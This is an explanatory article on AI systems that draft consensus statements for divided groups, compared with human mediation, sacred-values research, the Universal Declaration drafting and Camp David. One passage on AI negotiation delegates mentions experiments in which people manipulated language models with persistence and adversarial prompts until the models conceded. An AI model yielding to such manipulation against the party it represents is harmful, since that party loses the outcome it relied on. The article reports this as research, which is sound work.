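# AI systems drafting agreements between groups with opposed values

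## What does it mean for an AI system to draft an agreement?

An AI system that drafts agreements takes in the written views of people who disagree, writes a text that all of them might accept, and revises it after they criticise it. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Human mediators have worked in much the same way for decades in peace talks, strikes and commercial disputes, but the two traditions often use the same words for different things. In an AI experiment, "agreement" usually means that participants rated a text favourably, while in a labour dispute it means a contract that fixes people's pay for years.

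### Mediation, arbitration, voting and plain negotiation

The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) defines mediation as a process in which a third party, with the consent of those in conflict, helps them develop an agreement acceptable to all of them. The parties are the people or groups who must accept the agreement, and any of them can refuse. *Notes on Mediation* (2021), from UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, states that a mediator cannot impose a settlement but may recommend terms if the parties ask for them. Mediators can therefore substantially influence an agreement's content. *Collective Bargaining Mediation* (2026), a leaflet from the US government's Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service (FMCS), says a mediator's ordinary tasks include rephrasing proposals, carrying them between union and employer, and making substantive recommendations.

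An arbitrator hears both sides and makes a decision that binds them. American unions and employers typically go to arbitration when they disagree about what an existing contract means, as FMCS's *The Arbitration Program* (2026) explains, and the arbitrator normally has 60 days after the record closes to issue an award. When they are bargaining over a new contract, they can call a mediator, who has no authority to set its terms, according to FMCS's *Arbitration FAQs*. Some procedures combine mediation and arbitration. FLRA's *Mediation-Arbitration ("Med-Arb")* describes one for disputes inside the US federal government, in which a hearing follows immediately if mediation fails and the arbitrator rules on whatever the parties left open. A party that refuses a proposal during mediation therefore risks having the arbitrator decide the issue.

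A vote settles a question over the losers' objections. Edward Derwinski, a former congressman, gave an example at a State Department conference whose papers appear in Bendahmane and McDonald's *International Negotiation* (1984). Sponsors of a public works bill put dams, bridges and highways into enough districts to collect 218 votes in the House and 51 in the Senate. They bargain for those votes, but they don't need the other 217 House members to agree. At the same conference, the political scientist William Zartman defined negotiation as combining different positions into "a single unanimous joint decision". Two parties can do this by themselves. Thomas Colosi, an experienced labor mediator, thought that they bring in an outsider when they no longer trust each other, and that mediation is otherwise just more negotiation, which still requires everyone to agree.

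### Positions, interests and values

Imagine a town with a stone cross on the courthouse lawn. A veterans' association put it up in the 1950s, with the names of the town's war dead around the base. Some residents want it removed, others want it left alone, and a lawyer has written to the council.

"Keep it" and "take it down" are positions, or what people demand. Interests are the needs and fears those demands are meant to address. Families of the dead want somewhere to stand on Veterans Day. The council treasurer wants to avoid a lawsuit. A Jewish resident who goes to the courthouse to pay her property tax wants to feel that the building is hers as much as anyone's. The distinction comes from Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who co-wrote the negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*. In Bendahmane and McDonald's volume, he advised looking behind positions instead of arguing about them.

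The advice works because one interest can usually be met in several ways. The psychologist Dean Pruitt gave the conference an example from the end of the 1973 war, when the Israeli army had surrounded an Egyptian army. Food and medicine had to reach the soldiers along a single road, and both governments demanded control of it. Those positions were incompatible, but Henry Kissinger, the American mediator, worked out that the interests behind them were compatible. Israel cared about keeping military supplies off the road, and Egypt cared about not appearing to let Israel run it. So the United Nations manned the checkpoints in plain view, and the Israelis watched the road from a distance.

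A value is a conviction about what is right. Fisher listed conflicting values separately from conflicting interests as a source of disputes between countries, and the town shows why the distinction matters. Moving the cross to the churchyard across the street would give the families their place to stand and would probably satisfy the lawyer. It would do little for a resident who believes that a community ought to honour God on its common ground, because he objects to moving the cross at all. Leaving the cross in place and adding other symbols around it would not satisfy someone who believes that government should stay out of religion altogether. In practice, values and interests can be hard to tell apart, because people often describe an interest as a principle, and sometimes a principle as an interest. A mediator can look for the difference by asking whether any substitute would be acceptable.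 If every substitute looks like a betrayal, the dispute is at least partly about values, and a Kissinger-style solution may not exist.

### Terms from the mediator's trade

In a single-text negotiation, the mediator controls one draft and everyone else criticises it. *Overview of the One-Text Procedure*, a short practitioners' guide, gives all drafting authority to one drafter or team and asks the parties to explain how and why the current version is unacceptable, rather than write rival versions. American mediators used this method in the 1978 Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel.

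A mediator can meet with all the parties together, in a joint session, or with one party privately, in a caucus. In the town, the mediator might meet with the veterans' association alone and learn that it would accept a move if someone else proposed it. UNCITRAL expects mediators to tell the other parties about a caucus, and to keep what that party says confidential if it asks. It adds that fair treatment does not require equal treatment, so one side may get more of the mediator's time.

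Neutrality means having no preference among the possible outcomes. It is different from impartiality, which means treating the parties even-handedly and is described in the United Nations guidance as "not synonymous with neutrality". An impartial UN mediator should treat a government and a rebel army fairly and have no material stake in the result. But the mediator is not neutral about every outcome, because they cannot endorse a peace agreement that grants amnesty for genocide, even if both sides would sign it.

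Endorsement is a person's reported approval of a text, and it doesn't commit them to anything. Ratification is the vote or formal act by which the people represented accept what their negotiators agreed, and it commits them to the text. For example, members of the American Postal Workers Union ratified their 2024–2027 contract by 34,867 votes to 1,863, according to APWU's *Tentative Agreement Ratification Process*. Union members usually take no direct part in the bargaining, so this vote is their chance to judge whether the negotiators could have done better, according to the labor scholar Rebecca Givan in Rutgers' *How important is a "ratification vote" in union contracts?* States also ratify treaties. An international conference can adopt a treaty's wording by a two-thirds vote, and a minister can sign it subject to ratification, but neither act binds the state to the treaty, according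 to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. Signing does oblige the state not to undermine the treaty in the meantime.

### What the software does

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. Given "The council should move the", it assigns a probability to every word that might follow, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Its developers train it by running a huge amount of human writing through a network of adjustable numbers, changing the numbers slightly each time to make the word that actually came next more probable. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) reports that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was trained on about 500 billion words, which would take a person some 56,000 years to read. A program that predicts arguments about public monuments well enough can also produce them. But Sharoff points out that such a model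 works within the patterns of language, which may not match the facts, so it can invent a fluent but false history of a monument.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples. It starts with the numbers left by the first training and adjusts them to shift the model toward a particular job. The Habermas Machine's developers fine-tuned one copy of a language model on group statements that participants in their experiments had rated highly. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the developers could instead have given an ordinary chatbot written instructions.

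They fine-tuned another copy of the language model into a reward model, which outputs a score instead of text. It takes one person's written opinion and a draft statement, and estimates how much that person would agree with the draft. The developers had asked participants to write down their views and then rank several candidate statements, and they trained the reward model on those rankings. Suppose the reward model receives the tax-paying resident's paragraph about the courthouse and two drafts, one that calls the cross "part of our shared heritage" and one that calls it "a memorial that means different things to different neighbours". It should score the second draft higher for her. Companies that build chatbots also train on human preferences, but they aim for output that human raters prefer, whereas a system drafting for a divided group needs a separate prediction for each member.

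The score predicts only how much the resident will like a paragraph. She might like one that is wrong about when the cross was put up, or one she would vote against if it required her to give anything up, and neither problem would change the score.

### Who the system works for

A language model can do very different work in a dispute depending on whom it serves. When it drafts an agreement, it writes for all the parties at once. Tessler and colleagues describe its output as statements "intended for approval by the involved parties", and they leave gathering opinions and managing live discussion to other people or systems. A drafter does less than a mediator, who also decides who meets whom, when, and what to raise first.

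Some systems also mediate the conversation between the parties. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared AI and human mediators in disputes between buyers and sellers. The AI mediators suggested trade-offs far more often, averaging 0.38 on the study's measure against 0.07 for the humans, and sellers earned more points with them when the dispute had more room for mutual gain. This result is of limited use to the town, because a buyer and seller can trade a refund for a retracted review, but it is much less clear what someone would trade for a conviction about church and state.

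An AI system can also assist a human mediator. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that talks privately with each negotiator before the joint session, a stage that mediators often skip for lack of time. The software can hold all these conversations at once. Its designers tested it on people preparing for a conflict between roommates, and they describe it as a complement to the human mediator. In the town, such a system might help the veterans' association work out what it most wants to protect, and a person would still write the draft.

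An AI adviser to one party serves that party's interests, unlike a neutral drafter. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) divides earlier work on such systems into advisers that make suggestions, coaches that review a negotiation afterwards, and delegates that bargain in the person's place. Delegates are risky. The same paper cites experiments in which human opponents exploited language models through persistence and adversarial prompts (messages worded to manipulate the model), and others in which the models conceded where a person would have held out. By its account, only a small body of work has put language models in the neutral position between the parties, so most of what researchers know about AI and negotiation comes from systems that helped one party or acted as one. A model's skill at winning terms for the veterans' association is weak evidence that it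 would write a fair draft for everyone.

### What comes out at the end

AI systems in this field produce texts that can look alike but serve different purposes. One kind, a summary of views, reports who thinks what. Pol.is, an online consultation tool, has participants vote on one another's short statements and groups people who vote alike. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts Pol.is's maps of disagreement with systems that write one consensus statement. A summary for the town might report that most residents would accept a move and that a firm group on each side would not. The summary is judged on its accuracy and doesn't need anyone's approval.

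A statement written for people to endorse has to win their approval, but it doesn't have to settle what to do. Both sides of a dispute over a courthouse war memorial might endorse "Our town should honour its war dead in a way that leaves every resident feeling welcome at the courthouse", but that doesn't tell the council whether to remove the memorial. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites critics who think approval isn't enough even for a statement. They want participants to be able to trace how the text used their contributions, and to contest it.

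A binding agreement assigns duties. The town's agreement might require the council to move the cross to the churchyard by May 1, the veterans' association to pay for the new foundation, and the residents who threatened to sue to drop their claim. UNCITRAL advises that a settlement state the conditions of performance unambiguously, because a court may have to enforce them. United Nations guidance recommends making peace agreements as precise as possible, so that the parties have less to fight over afterwards. The vague wording that helps the sentence about a welcoming courthouse win approval would be a defect in a binding agreement.

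A diplomatic text is binding if the parties intended to bind themselves, whatever its title. The United Nations treaty guide gives the 1992 Rio Declaration as an example of a text that states aspirations and creates no obligations, while the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, between Britain and China, is a treaty.

Most of the evidence on AI drafting concerns statements that people endorse, while most of the evidence from diplomacy and labor relations concerns binding agreements. A participant in an AI experiment gives nothing up by approving a paragraph about immigration, whereas a postal worker who votes for a contract has to work under it. High approval in the experiments is therefore weak evidence that the same people would ratify an agreement that imposes duties on them. The evidence from human negotiations also has a gap, because labor contracts mostly cover things that can be divided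 or traded, such as pay and hours, and the residents arguing over the cross may not be able to divide what they disagree about.

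## Can groups with opposed values agree on anything?

A union that wants a 6% raise and an employer that offers 2% can settle at 4%, or at 3% plus an extra week of holiday. Most of what they bargain over has a price, so each can compensate the other for a loss. The resident who wants a cross at the courthouse because he believes his town should honour God has no such midpoint, since a smaller cross would not give him half of what he wants. Compensation could even make things worse. If the council offered the veterans' association $50,000 to give up the cross, members might well be insulted, because the offer puts a price on something they think shouldn't have one.

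Psychologists call a value sacred, whether or not it is religious, when people refuse to trade it for any amount of material benefit. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, write that differences over such values tend to make political disputes much harder to resolve. Earlier laboratory studies gave some support to the cynical view that everyone has a price, but they mostly asked North American undergraduates unrealistic questions with little at stake. The students got angry when asked to trade a sacred value for a reward, yet their commitments shifted easily enough that some researchers called the values "pseudosacred".

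### Paying people to give up what is sacred

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports surveys of 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

All the participants opposed the compromises the researchers asked about. The researchers used the term "moral absolutists" for those who rejected any trade for peace, however much their people would gain. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists about giving up land. Among the students, 54% were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of return, the claim of Palestinian refugees to go back to their former homes inside Israel. Around 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

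Each participant then reacted to a hypothetical peace deal, which the researchers picked at random from three versions. The basic version contained only the painful compromise. Another added a material benefit. The last left out the benefit and had the enemy give up something sacred of its own. The researchers wrote two sets of deals for each population, and one set for each looked like this:

| Participants | Basic deal | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
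| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settlers | Two states; Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to the right of return |
| Students | Two states; Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
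| Refugees | Two states; Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The researchers wanted the symbolic concessions to have no practical value. In the settlers' basic deal, for instance, Israel already takes in no refugees, so it gains no practical benefit when Palestinians renounce the right to return.

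When a deal came with money or a promise of peace, participants who opposed the compromise but didn't consider the issue sacred were less angry and less supportive of violent resistance to it, as an economist would expect. Those who did consider the issue sacred responded to the same additions with more anger, disgust and support for violence. This split among students and settlers is unlikely to be chance, since the p-values were all below 0.0065, but p-values don't measure how much angrier anyone became.

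The symbolic concession softened the absolutists' reactions. Among students, it multiplied the odds of intense anger and disgust by 0.518. If half of a group would otherwise have reacted that strongly, about a third would do so with the concession. It cut the odds of intense support for a violent response by three quarters among settlers, and the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack by nearly half among refugees. None of these groups became more confident that the deal would be carried out peacefully, so they don't seem to have reasoned that a humbled enemy would be more likely to keep its word.

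These were reactions to imaginary deals, and being less outraged by a deal is still far from accepting it. The concession also reduced anger more consistently than it reduced support for violence, which Ginges and colleagues report fell among settlers and refugees but not among students. Still, some politicians were asking for much the same kind of concession. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said in 2006 that if Israel apologised for 1948, "then we can talk about negotiating" over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. But Ramadan Shallah, who led Palestinian Islamic Jihad, told Atran and Axelrod in 2009 that he would never accept a state of Israel, according to *What Sustains Wars*.

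Atran, an anthropologist, later reported the backfire effect among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians as well. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), he adds that it appears even for values that initially had no religious content, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. These reports come from the same circle of researchers, so they are weaker evidence than an outside replication would be. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* tested a related question, whether information about losses changes minds, and found that a warning about a concrete future threat to Israeli democracy could shift the attitudes of non-religious Israelis. That result fits the older finding that people will sometimes trade one sacred value for another, since democracy is also a value, but the study did not test whether payments backfire.

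A mediator risks doing harm by looking for a trade before finding out what each party holds sacred. The AI mediators' readiness to suggest trade-offs helped buyers and sellers, but it could do damage with the veterans' association.

### The same rule for different reasons

Suppose a town council votes to move a cross from public land to a churchyard. One member votes yes because she thinks government should stay out of religion, and another because he thinks a cross belongs on consecrated ground. They can agree to move the cross without settling their disagreement about why.

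The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people in a legal dispute agree on a result and on narrow, low-level reasons for it, but leave fundamental principles alone (*Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, 1995). His lectures on the subject, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, open with John Stuart Mill's remark that there is often agreement on secondary ends "among persons who differ in their ultimate standard". Sunstein thinks such agreements matter well beyond the courts, including in democratic discussion.

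The philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, which he set out most fully in *Political Liberalism* (1993), is more demanding. Citizens with different religions and moral philosophies accept the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. A Christian might support freedom of religion because forced faith is worthless to God, and an atheist because people should run their own lives. Rawls wanted them to agree on the principle itself and hold it as a moral commitment, whereas Sunstein's judges can settle a case without agreeing on any principle that general.

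The Universal Declaration of Human Rights needed wording that people with this kind of disagreement could accept. Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the drafting committee, described an early conversation in her memoirs, which the United Nations quotes in its history of the text. Peng Chun Chang of China argued that there is more than one kind of ultimate reality, and Charles Malik of Lebanon replied with the philosophy of Thomas Aquinas. Chang then suggested that UN staff might spend a few months studying Confucianism.

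John Humphrey, the Canadian head of the UN's human rights division, prepared a blueprint for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and René Cassin of France wrote the first draft in the summer of 1947. The 18-member Commission on Human Rights revised the text in Geneva that December and sent it to governments for comment. It finished another version in June 1948. A committee of the General Assembly then spent 81 meetings on this version and received 168 texts proposing amendments, according to the procedural history published with Cançado Trindade's *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*.

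Article 1 of the draft said that human beings "are endowed by nature with reason and conscience". Brazil wanted it to say that they were created in the image and likeness of God, according to the United Nations' *Recapitulation of amendments to article 1 of the draft Declaration* (1948). The Belgian delegate proposed deleting "by nature" instead, because the words could lead to long philosophical arguments. Chang agreed. According to the summary record, the United Nations' *Ninety-sixth meeting* (1948), he said that China's large population had its own ideals, such as good manners and consideration for others. He would not ask to include them in the declaration, and he hoped that his colleagues would show the same restraint about their metaphysical ideas.

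Delegates removed "by nature" by 29 votes to 4, with 9 abstentions, according to Columbia University's *Article 1*. National History Day's *The Origin of Human Rights* quotes Chang's view that believers could still find God in the article while others accepted it on their own terms. Both religious and secular delegates had to give up a phrase they would have liked. This resembles the mutual symbolic concessions in the Israeli and Palestinian experiments, although the delegates gave up words in a preamble-like article, not a claim to land.

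UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had meanwhile tried to work out the philosophical grounds of human rights first. In 1947 it sent a questionnaire to between 150 and 170 people and institutions and got about 60 replies. The Commission voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to distribute the resulting report to member states. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, writing in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018), describes members who apparently had no idea the survey was under way and were confused and even angry about it. A turf dispute may therefore explain the vote just as well as a reluctance to debate the grounds of human rights.

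The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none. Eight states abstained: the Soviet Union, Byelorussia, Ukraine, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

### What happens when someone applies the rule

The obvious objection is that people who share only the words have postponed their conflict until someone has to apply those words. Herbert Read, a British art historian who answered UNESCO's survey, thought that the vocabulary of rights could not cross borders "without ambiguity and misunderstanding". Drafters sometimes choose vague wording on purpose, but the problem can arise even when everyone is trying to be clear.

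On the night of the vote on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Egypt's delegate told the Assembly that his country could not ignore religious limits on Muslim women marrying men of other faiths, and that it did not fully accept a right to change one's religion. He then voted for the Declaration and said that Egypt intended to apply it in all honesty. The United Nations' *183rd plenary meeting* (1948) lists the marriage article among the articles adopted unanimously. Egypt and the other governments had still not agreed on whether a Muslim woman in Cairo could marry a Christian.

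Yugoslavia's delegate complained that the Declaration put too much weight on individual political and civil rights and too little on social rights, and he abstained. The disagreement continued when the UN turned to the binding convention it had planned as a follow-up. In Cançado Trindade's account, the deep ideological divisions of the 1950s led states to sort rights into categories, and they ended up with two covenants, one for civil and political rights and the other for economic, social and cultural rights. This is fairly good evidence for the objection, because states had kept these rights together in a text that bound nobody but had more trouble doing so once they were writing law.

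Sunstein argues that people who disagree about an abstraction can look for agreement on something more particular. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreements on abstract phrases, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular practices. Agreeing on phrases makes it possible to write a constitution, and agreeing on practices lets people live under it. On this view, judges and citizens settle cases one at a time, on narrow grounds, without first agreeing on what equality is, and nobody should expect the phrase "equality under the law" to decide a case.

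The reply is convincing for a country with courts, where a judge has to decide and the losing side has to comply, but a mediator has no such power. Some disputes also get harder to settle as they get more specific. Everyone in the town may accept that the courthouse should welcome all residents and still disagree about the cross. The evidence from the Declaration is mixed. Its wording did not prevent the fight over the covenants, but Cançado Trindade also credits it with inspiring more than seventy human rights treaties, so later negotiators were able to build on the shared phrases.

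### Truces

Two groups can also agree because neither is strong enough to win. Rawls called this a modus vivendi and used Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century as his example. Both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, they did so to avoid a conflict neither could win, and either side would have stopped if it had become dominant.

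In the courthouse dispute, the veterans' association might agree to move the cross because it has only three votes on a council of seven, and its opponents might agree to pay for the new foundation because they fear a long campaign. If the association has four votes after the next election, it could bring the cross back. Doing so would not break faith with anyone, because nobody had accepted the move as right.

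A truce can look like an overlapping consensus because both groups sign and comply. The difference would appear if the balance of power shifted, so a mediator could ask each group what it would do if it gained a majority. A participant's high rating of an AI-written statement doesn't show what they would do in that situation. A truce can still be useful, and in a violent conflict it may be worth more than shared principles. Rawls also thought that a truce could become a real consensus over time, as people who had reluctantly accepted a constitution came to value how it worked.

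### Writing down the disagreement

When groups cannot agree on a rule and have no truce to negotiate, they may still be able to agree on a description of where they differ, such as the one six women in Boston spent years producing.

On 30 December 1994, John Salvi shot and killed the receptionists at two abortion clinics in Brookline, Massachusetts, and injured five other people. The Public Conversations Project, which ran dialogues on divisive issues, invited three leaders from each side of the abortion debate to meet in secret. The six included the head of Planned Parenthood in Massachusetts and the director of the Catholic archdiocese's Pro-Life Office. They first met in September 1995 and agreed to four sessions, but went on to meet for more than 150 hours over five and a half years. They described the experience in *Talking with the Enemy* (Fowler, Gamble and colleagues, 2001), published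 in the *Boston Globe*.

The organisers told the women at the start that the talks would not aim for common ground or compromise. The women also agreed not to argue for their cause during meetings, which some still found agonising years later. One side would not say "unborn baby" and the other would not say "fetus", so they settled uneasily on "human fetus". They never agreed on what to call each other. Nicki Nichols Gamble of Planned Parenthood refused to call her opponents "prolife" because she considered her own cause prolife too.

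Their behaviour changed a good deal. They softened their public language, and reporters who knew nothing of the meetings noticed. The anti-abortion leaders warned Gamble when they thought she might be in physical danger. When a Virginia minister who had praised Salvi's "righteous deed" planned a trip to Boston, three of them wrote to tell him he was not welcome, and he stayed away.

None of the participants changed their position on abortion. Fowler and colleagues wrote that they had all "become firmer in our views" and that their differences reflected two irreconcilable worldviews. More than twenty years later, The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Abortion Talks’* reported that neither of the two participants it interviewed had changed her mind. Laura Chasin, who helped run the meetings, told the National Catholic Reporter that for many people the conflict involved incompatible ideas about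 what truth is and how to discern it.

The *Globe* essay contains a short statement from each side in its own words. The anti-abortion women wrote that they believed in "one universal truth", and that human life is sacred from conception. The other women wrote that they recognised no single truth of that kind, and that they respected a woman's moral capacity to decide. All six were able to sign the essay because the joint text around those statements described the disagreement accurately and did not try to resolve it.

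Even then, a dispute over language they shared nearly stopped them. The anti-abortion women wanted to cite the inalienable right to life in the Declaration of Independence. The other three objected passionately because they also cherished the Declaration and read it as affirming every person's right to life and liberty. A drafter looking for common language would probably have picked that quotation because both sides revered it.

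The talks are one case, described mostly by people who volunteered for them and stayed for years. Other leaders might have left after the first evening, and nobody can tell how much violence, if any, the talks prevented. The six also attended as individuals, so no organisation had to approve what they wrote. For the town, a similar text might record that some residents see the cross as a memorial and others as a government endorsement of Christianity, and that both groups want the names of the dead to stay in public view. The council would still have to decide where to put the cross.

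## How does redrafting a single text produce agreement?

If the town council asked both groups for written proposals about the cross, each group would read the other's as an attack. Roger Fisher preferred to have a mediator write one draft that belonged to neither group, and to let both criticize it. In *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, Simmons credits Fisher with creating the method, although other accounts trace it to Louis Sohn, an international lawyer at Harvard.

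### The procedure

In *Getting to Yes*, Fisher and William Ury have the mediator first ask each party about its interests, without asking for offers, and then write a rough draft. In the town, the draft might be half a page proposing to move the cross to the churchyard and put a stone with the names of the dead on the lawn.

The mediator takes the draft to each group and asks what is wrong with it, rather than whether they accept it. The veterans might tell her that the churchyard gate is locked on weekdays, and a resident might worry that the new stone will be cross-shaped. She fixes what she can and comes back with another version. When she can't improve the draft further, she presents it as her recommendation and asks for a yes or a no. Each group can make its yes conditional on the other's, so neither concedes alone.

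A party risks less by criticizing a draft than by making a concession. A concession shows that the party can accept less, and its opponent can keep the concession and ask for another. Anwar Sadat, the president of Egypt, worried about this at Camp David. On the second day he privately gave Jimmy Carter, the American president, a list of changes he could accept to his own opening proposal. Carter recalls in his memoir, *Keeping Faith*, that Sadat warned him not to reveal them because doing so would destroy Sadat's negotiating strength. A party that objects to a mediator's clause hasn't accepted the rest of the draft, and it can truthfully tell its supporters that it has agreed to nothing.

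Who writes the draft also matters. Carter told Sadat and Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, that either of them might reluctantly accept a proposal from him that they would refuse from each other.

A party's criticism can still reveal what it would accept. If the veterans object to the churchyard gate but don't mention the move itself, the mediator will conclude that they can tolerate the move. A party that knows this has a reason to object to everything.

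### Thirteen days at Camp David

Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai peninsula, the West Bank and Gaza since the 1967 war. Carter brought Sadat and Begin to Camp David, his retreat in Maryland, from 5 to 17 September 1978. When Sadat arrived, Carter told him he would hold back any American proposal until Sadat and Begin had explored their differences.

On 6 September, at Camp David, Sadat read out an Egyptian plan whose demands included that Israel pay for the oil it had pumped from Egyptian wells. Begin went through it point by point the next morning, and before long Sadat was pounding the table. By that evening Sadat said they had reached a stalemate. At about this time Aharon Barak, Israel's attorney general, told William Quandt, an American official, that everyone was retreating to hard-line positions and that Carter needed to keep Sadat and Begin apart. Quandt recounted the conversation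 at a reunion of the negotiators, recorded in The Carter Center's *Camp David 25th Anniversary Forum* (2004).

The State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings*, the most complete official record of who met whom, lists no meeting of all three leaders after 7 September. Begin next visited Sadat to talk at 7:04 p.m. on the last day.

Carter told both leaders on 8 September that the Americans would write a draft. Begin thought this was a bad idea, because an American plan would become "the focal point of dissension" after the summit. Harold Saunders, an assistant secretary of state, wrote the draft the next day. The Americans gave the Israelis a version on the afternoon of 10 September and worked through their objections from 9:30 that night until 3:00 in the morning. Carter took Sadat through the revised text a few hours later. Egypt therefore first saw the draft after Israel had amended it,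 and Sadat's advisers complained that it was a retreat from earlier American positions.

On 13 September Carter spent almost eleven hours revising the text with Barak and Osama el-Baz, Sadat's foreign policy adviser. Barak later joked that Carter had stopped negotiating with the heads and started negotiating with the tails. Whatever the two advisers agreed was conditional, and they had to take it back to their delegations.

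The meeting record shows that after the leaders stopped bargaining face to face, two people they trusted took over, with Carter in the room and one text in front of them. This contradicts Hermann Eilts, the American ambassador to Egypt, who said in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that Egyptians and Israelis did no direct negotiating after the early sessions.

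### What changed between the drafts

Saunders's draft, *A Framework for Peace in the Middle East Agreed at Camp David*, can be compared with what the leaders signed eight days later:

| Subject | American draft, 9 September | Outcome, 17 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Territory taken in war | Quotes the phrase "inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war" from UN Resolution 242 | Cites Resolution 242 "in all its parts" and leaves the phrase out of the main text |
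| Settlements in the West Bank and Gaza | No new settlements and no expansion during negotiations | No mention |
| Jerusalem | A paragraph on free access and an undivided city | Separate letters stating each government's position |
| Settlements in Sinai | The peace treaty will set the timing of Israel's withdrawal | Letters recording the disagreement, and a vote in the Israeli parliament |

Carter writes that Begin told him on 12 September that he would not sign any document containing the phrase about territory. The wording in the United Nations' copy of the *Framework for Peace in the Middle East* (1978) let Begin avoid endorsing the phrase directly, while Sadat could point out that it was still in the resolution. The Americans handled other objections outside the draft. When Egypt's foreign minister complained that the text didn't call Israeli settlements illegal, Cyrus Vance, the secretary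 of state, told him that Carter would refer to that view in a speech, according to the Center for Israel Education's *September 11, 1978*.

At the reunion, Barak said that when the negotiators could not agree on specific wording, they made it more abstract until they could. They were exact about the near future, such as a meeting due within three months, and vaguer about later years. He thought this was honest because each side knew how the other read the ambiguous passages. Eilts, who was less impressed, recalled that the text on the West Bank and Gaza became more ambiguous with each draft, until nobody was quite sure what "autonomy" meant. Redrafting can therefore produce agreement by removing whatever people disagree about, and it is easy to mistake this for resolving the disagreement.

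Carter wrote the *Draft Framework for a Settlement in Sinai* himself on 12 September, in about half an hour according to his diary and three hours according to his memoir. It limited Egypt to one division within about 50 kilometres of the Suez Canal and reserved a strip 20 to 40 kilometres wide along the border for UN troops and lightly armed police. Sadat returned it in less than twenty minutes, asking for two changes that would please Israel. Negotiators can adjust distances and troop numbers until both sides are satisfied, much as they adjust pay and hours in a labor contract.

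It was harder to reach agreement on the Israeli settlements in Sinai. Sadat was willing to be flexible about when the settlers left, but he insisted that they leave. Begin had said that his right hand would fall off before he agreed to dismantle a settlement. He eventually agreed to let the Knesset, Israel's parliament, decide in a free vote, so he didn't have to make the concession himself. On the last afternoon Carter wrote out the exact language, which recorded that Egypt considered removal of the settlements a condition of peace and that Israel wanted to settle the issue during the treaty negotiations. The Knesset approved the agreements by 84 votes to 19, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the final day.

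### How many drafts were there?

*Getting to Yes* gives the usual figure of about 23 drafts in thirteen days, but the archive doesn't confirm it. Eilts counted 18 drafts of the framework for the West Bank and Gaza. The Sinai framework had its own drafts, so a total of 23 is possible, but Eilts didn't give a total. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit's records doesn't give one either. It describes files of successive, annotated versions of both documents, many of them undated.

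Any count depends on what is considered a draft. The negotiators marked up the 11 September version for their session two days later, and Vance recorded on a master copy which Israeli changes the Americans had accepted. One could reasonably count these marked-up copies as new drafts or as notes on old ones. Eilts, a participant, gave the figure of 18 from memory in an interview ten years later, but he at least specified which document he was counting.

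### How much did the method contribute?

Carter used the shared text to show the two sides how close they were. On the last Saturday night, Begin wanted to talk about settlements, but Carter first made him go through both documents paragraph by paragraph. They finished the Sinai document in an hour. Carter writes that he wanted the Israelis to realise how few differences remained, which would have been harder to see with two rival texts. Two days earlier, Moshe Dayan, Israel's foreign minister, had suggested listing each paragraph with the differences side by side, which would have drawn attention to the disputes.

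But Carter was also the president of the United States, which gave him advantages that a town mediator copying his drafting technique will not have. Strieff (2013), in *The President and the Peacemaker*, argues that neither side was likely to make a deal without American economic, military and political guarantees. Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador to Israel, thought that both countries were ready to settle over Sinai but that the dispute over the West Bank was not ready to be resolved. His view fits the results, since the same people used the same method on both subjects and reached a workable agreement only on Sinai.

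On 12 October, Egyptian and Israeli ministers met at Blair House in Washington to turn the Sinai framework into a treaty. This time the United States presented its draft at the start. It could do so because the leaders had already settled the main exchange of land for peace, so American officials had less need to hear each side out again. The ministers had a nearly complete text within weeks.

Then their governments asked for changes and argued over how closely to tie the treaty to Palestinian self-government and whether it took priority over Egypt's obligations to defend other Arab states. Carter had to fly to Cairo and Jerusalem in March 1979 to rescue the treaty, and his vice president, Walter Mondale, told The Carter Center's forum that they had come very close to failing. An early draft had saved the ministers time, but it couldn't bind their leaders, who were thousands of miles away.

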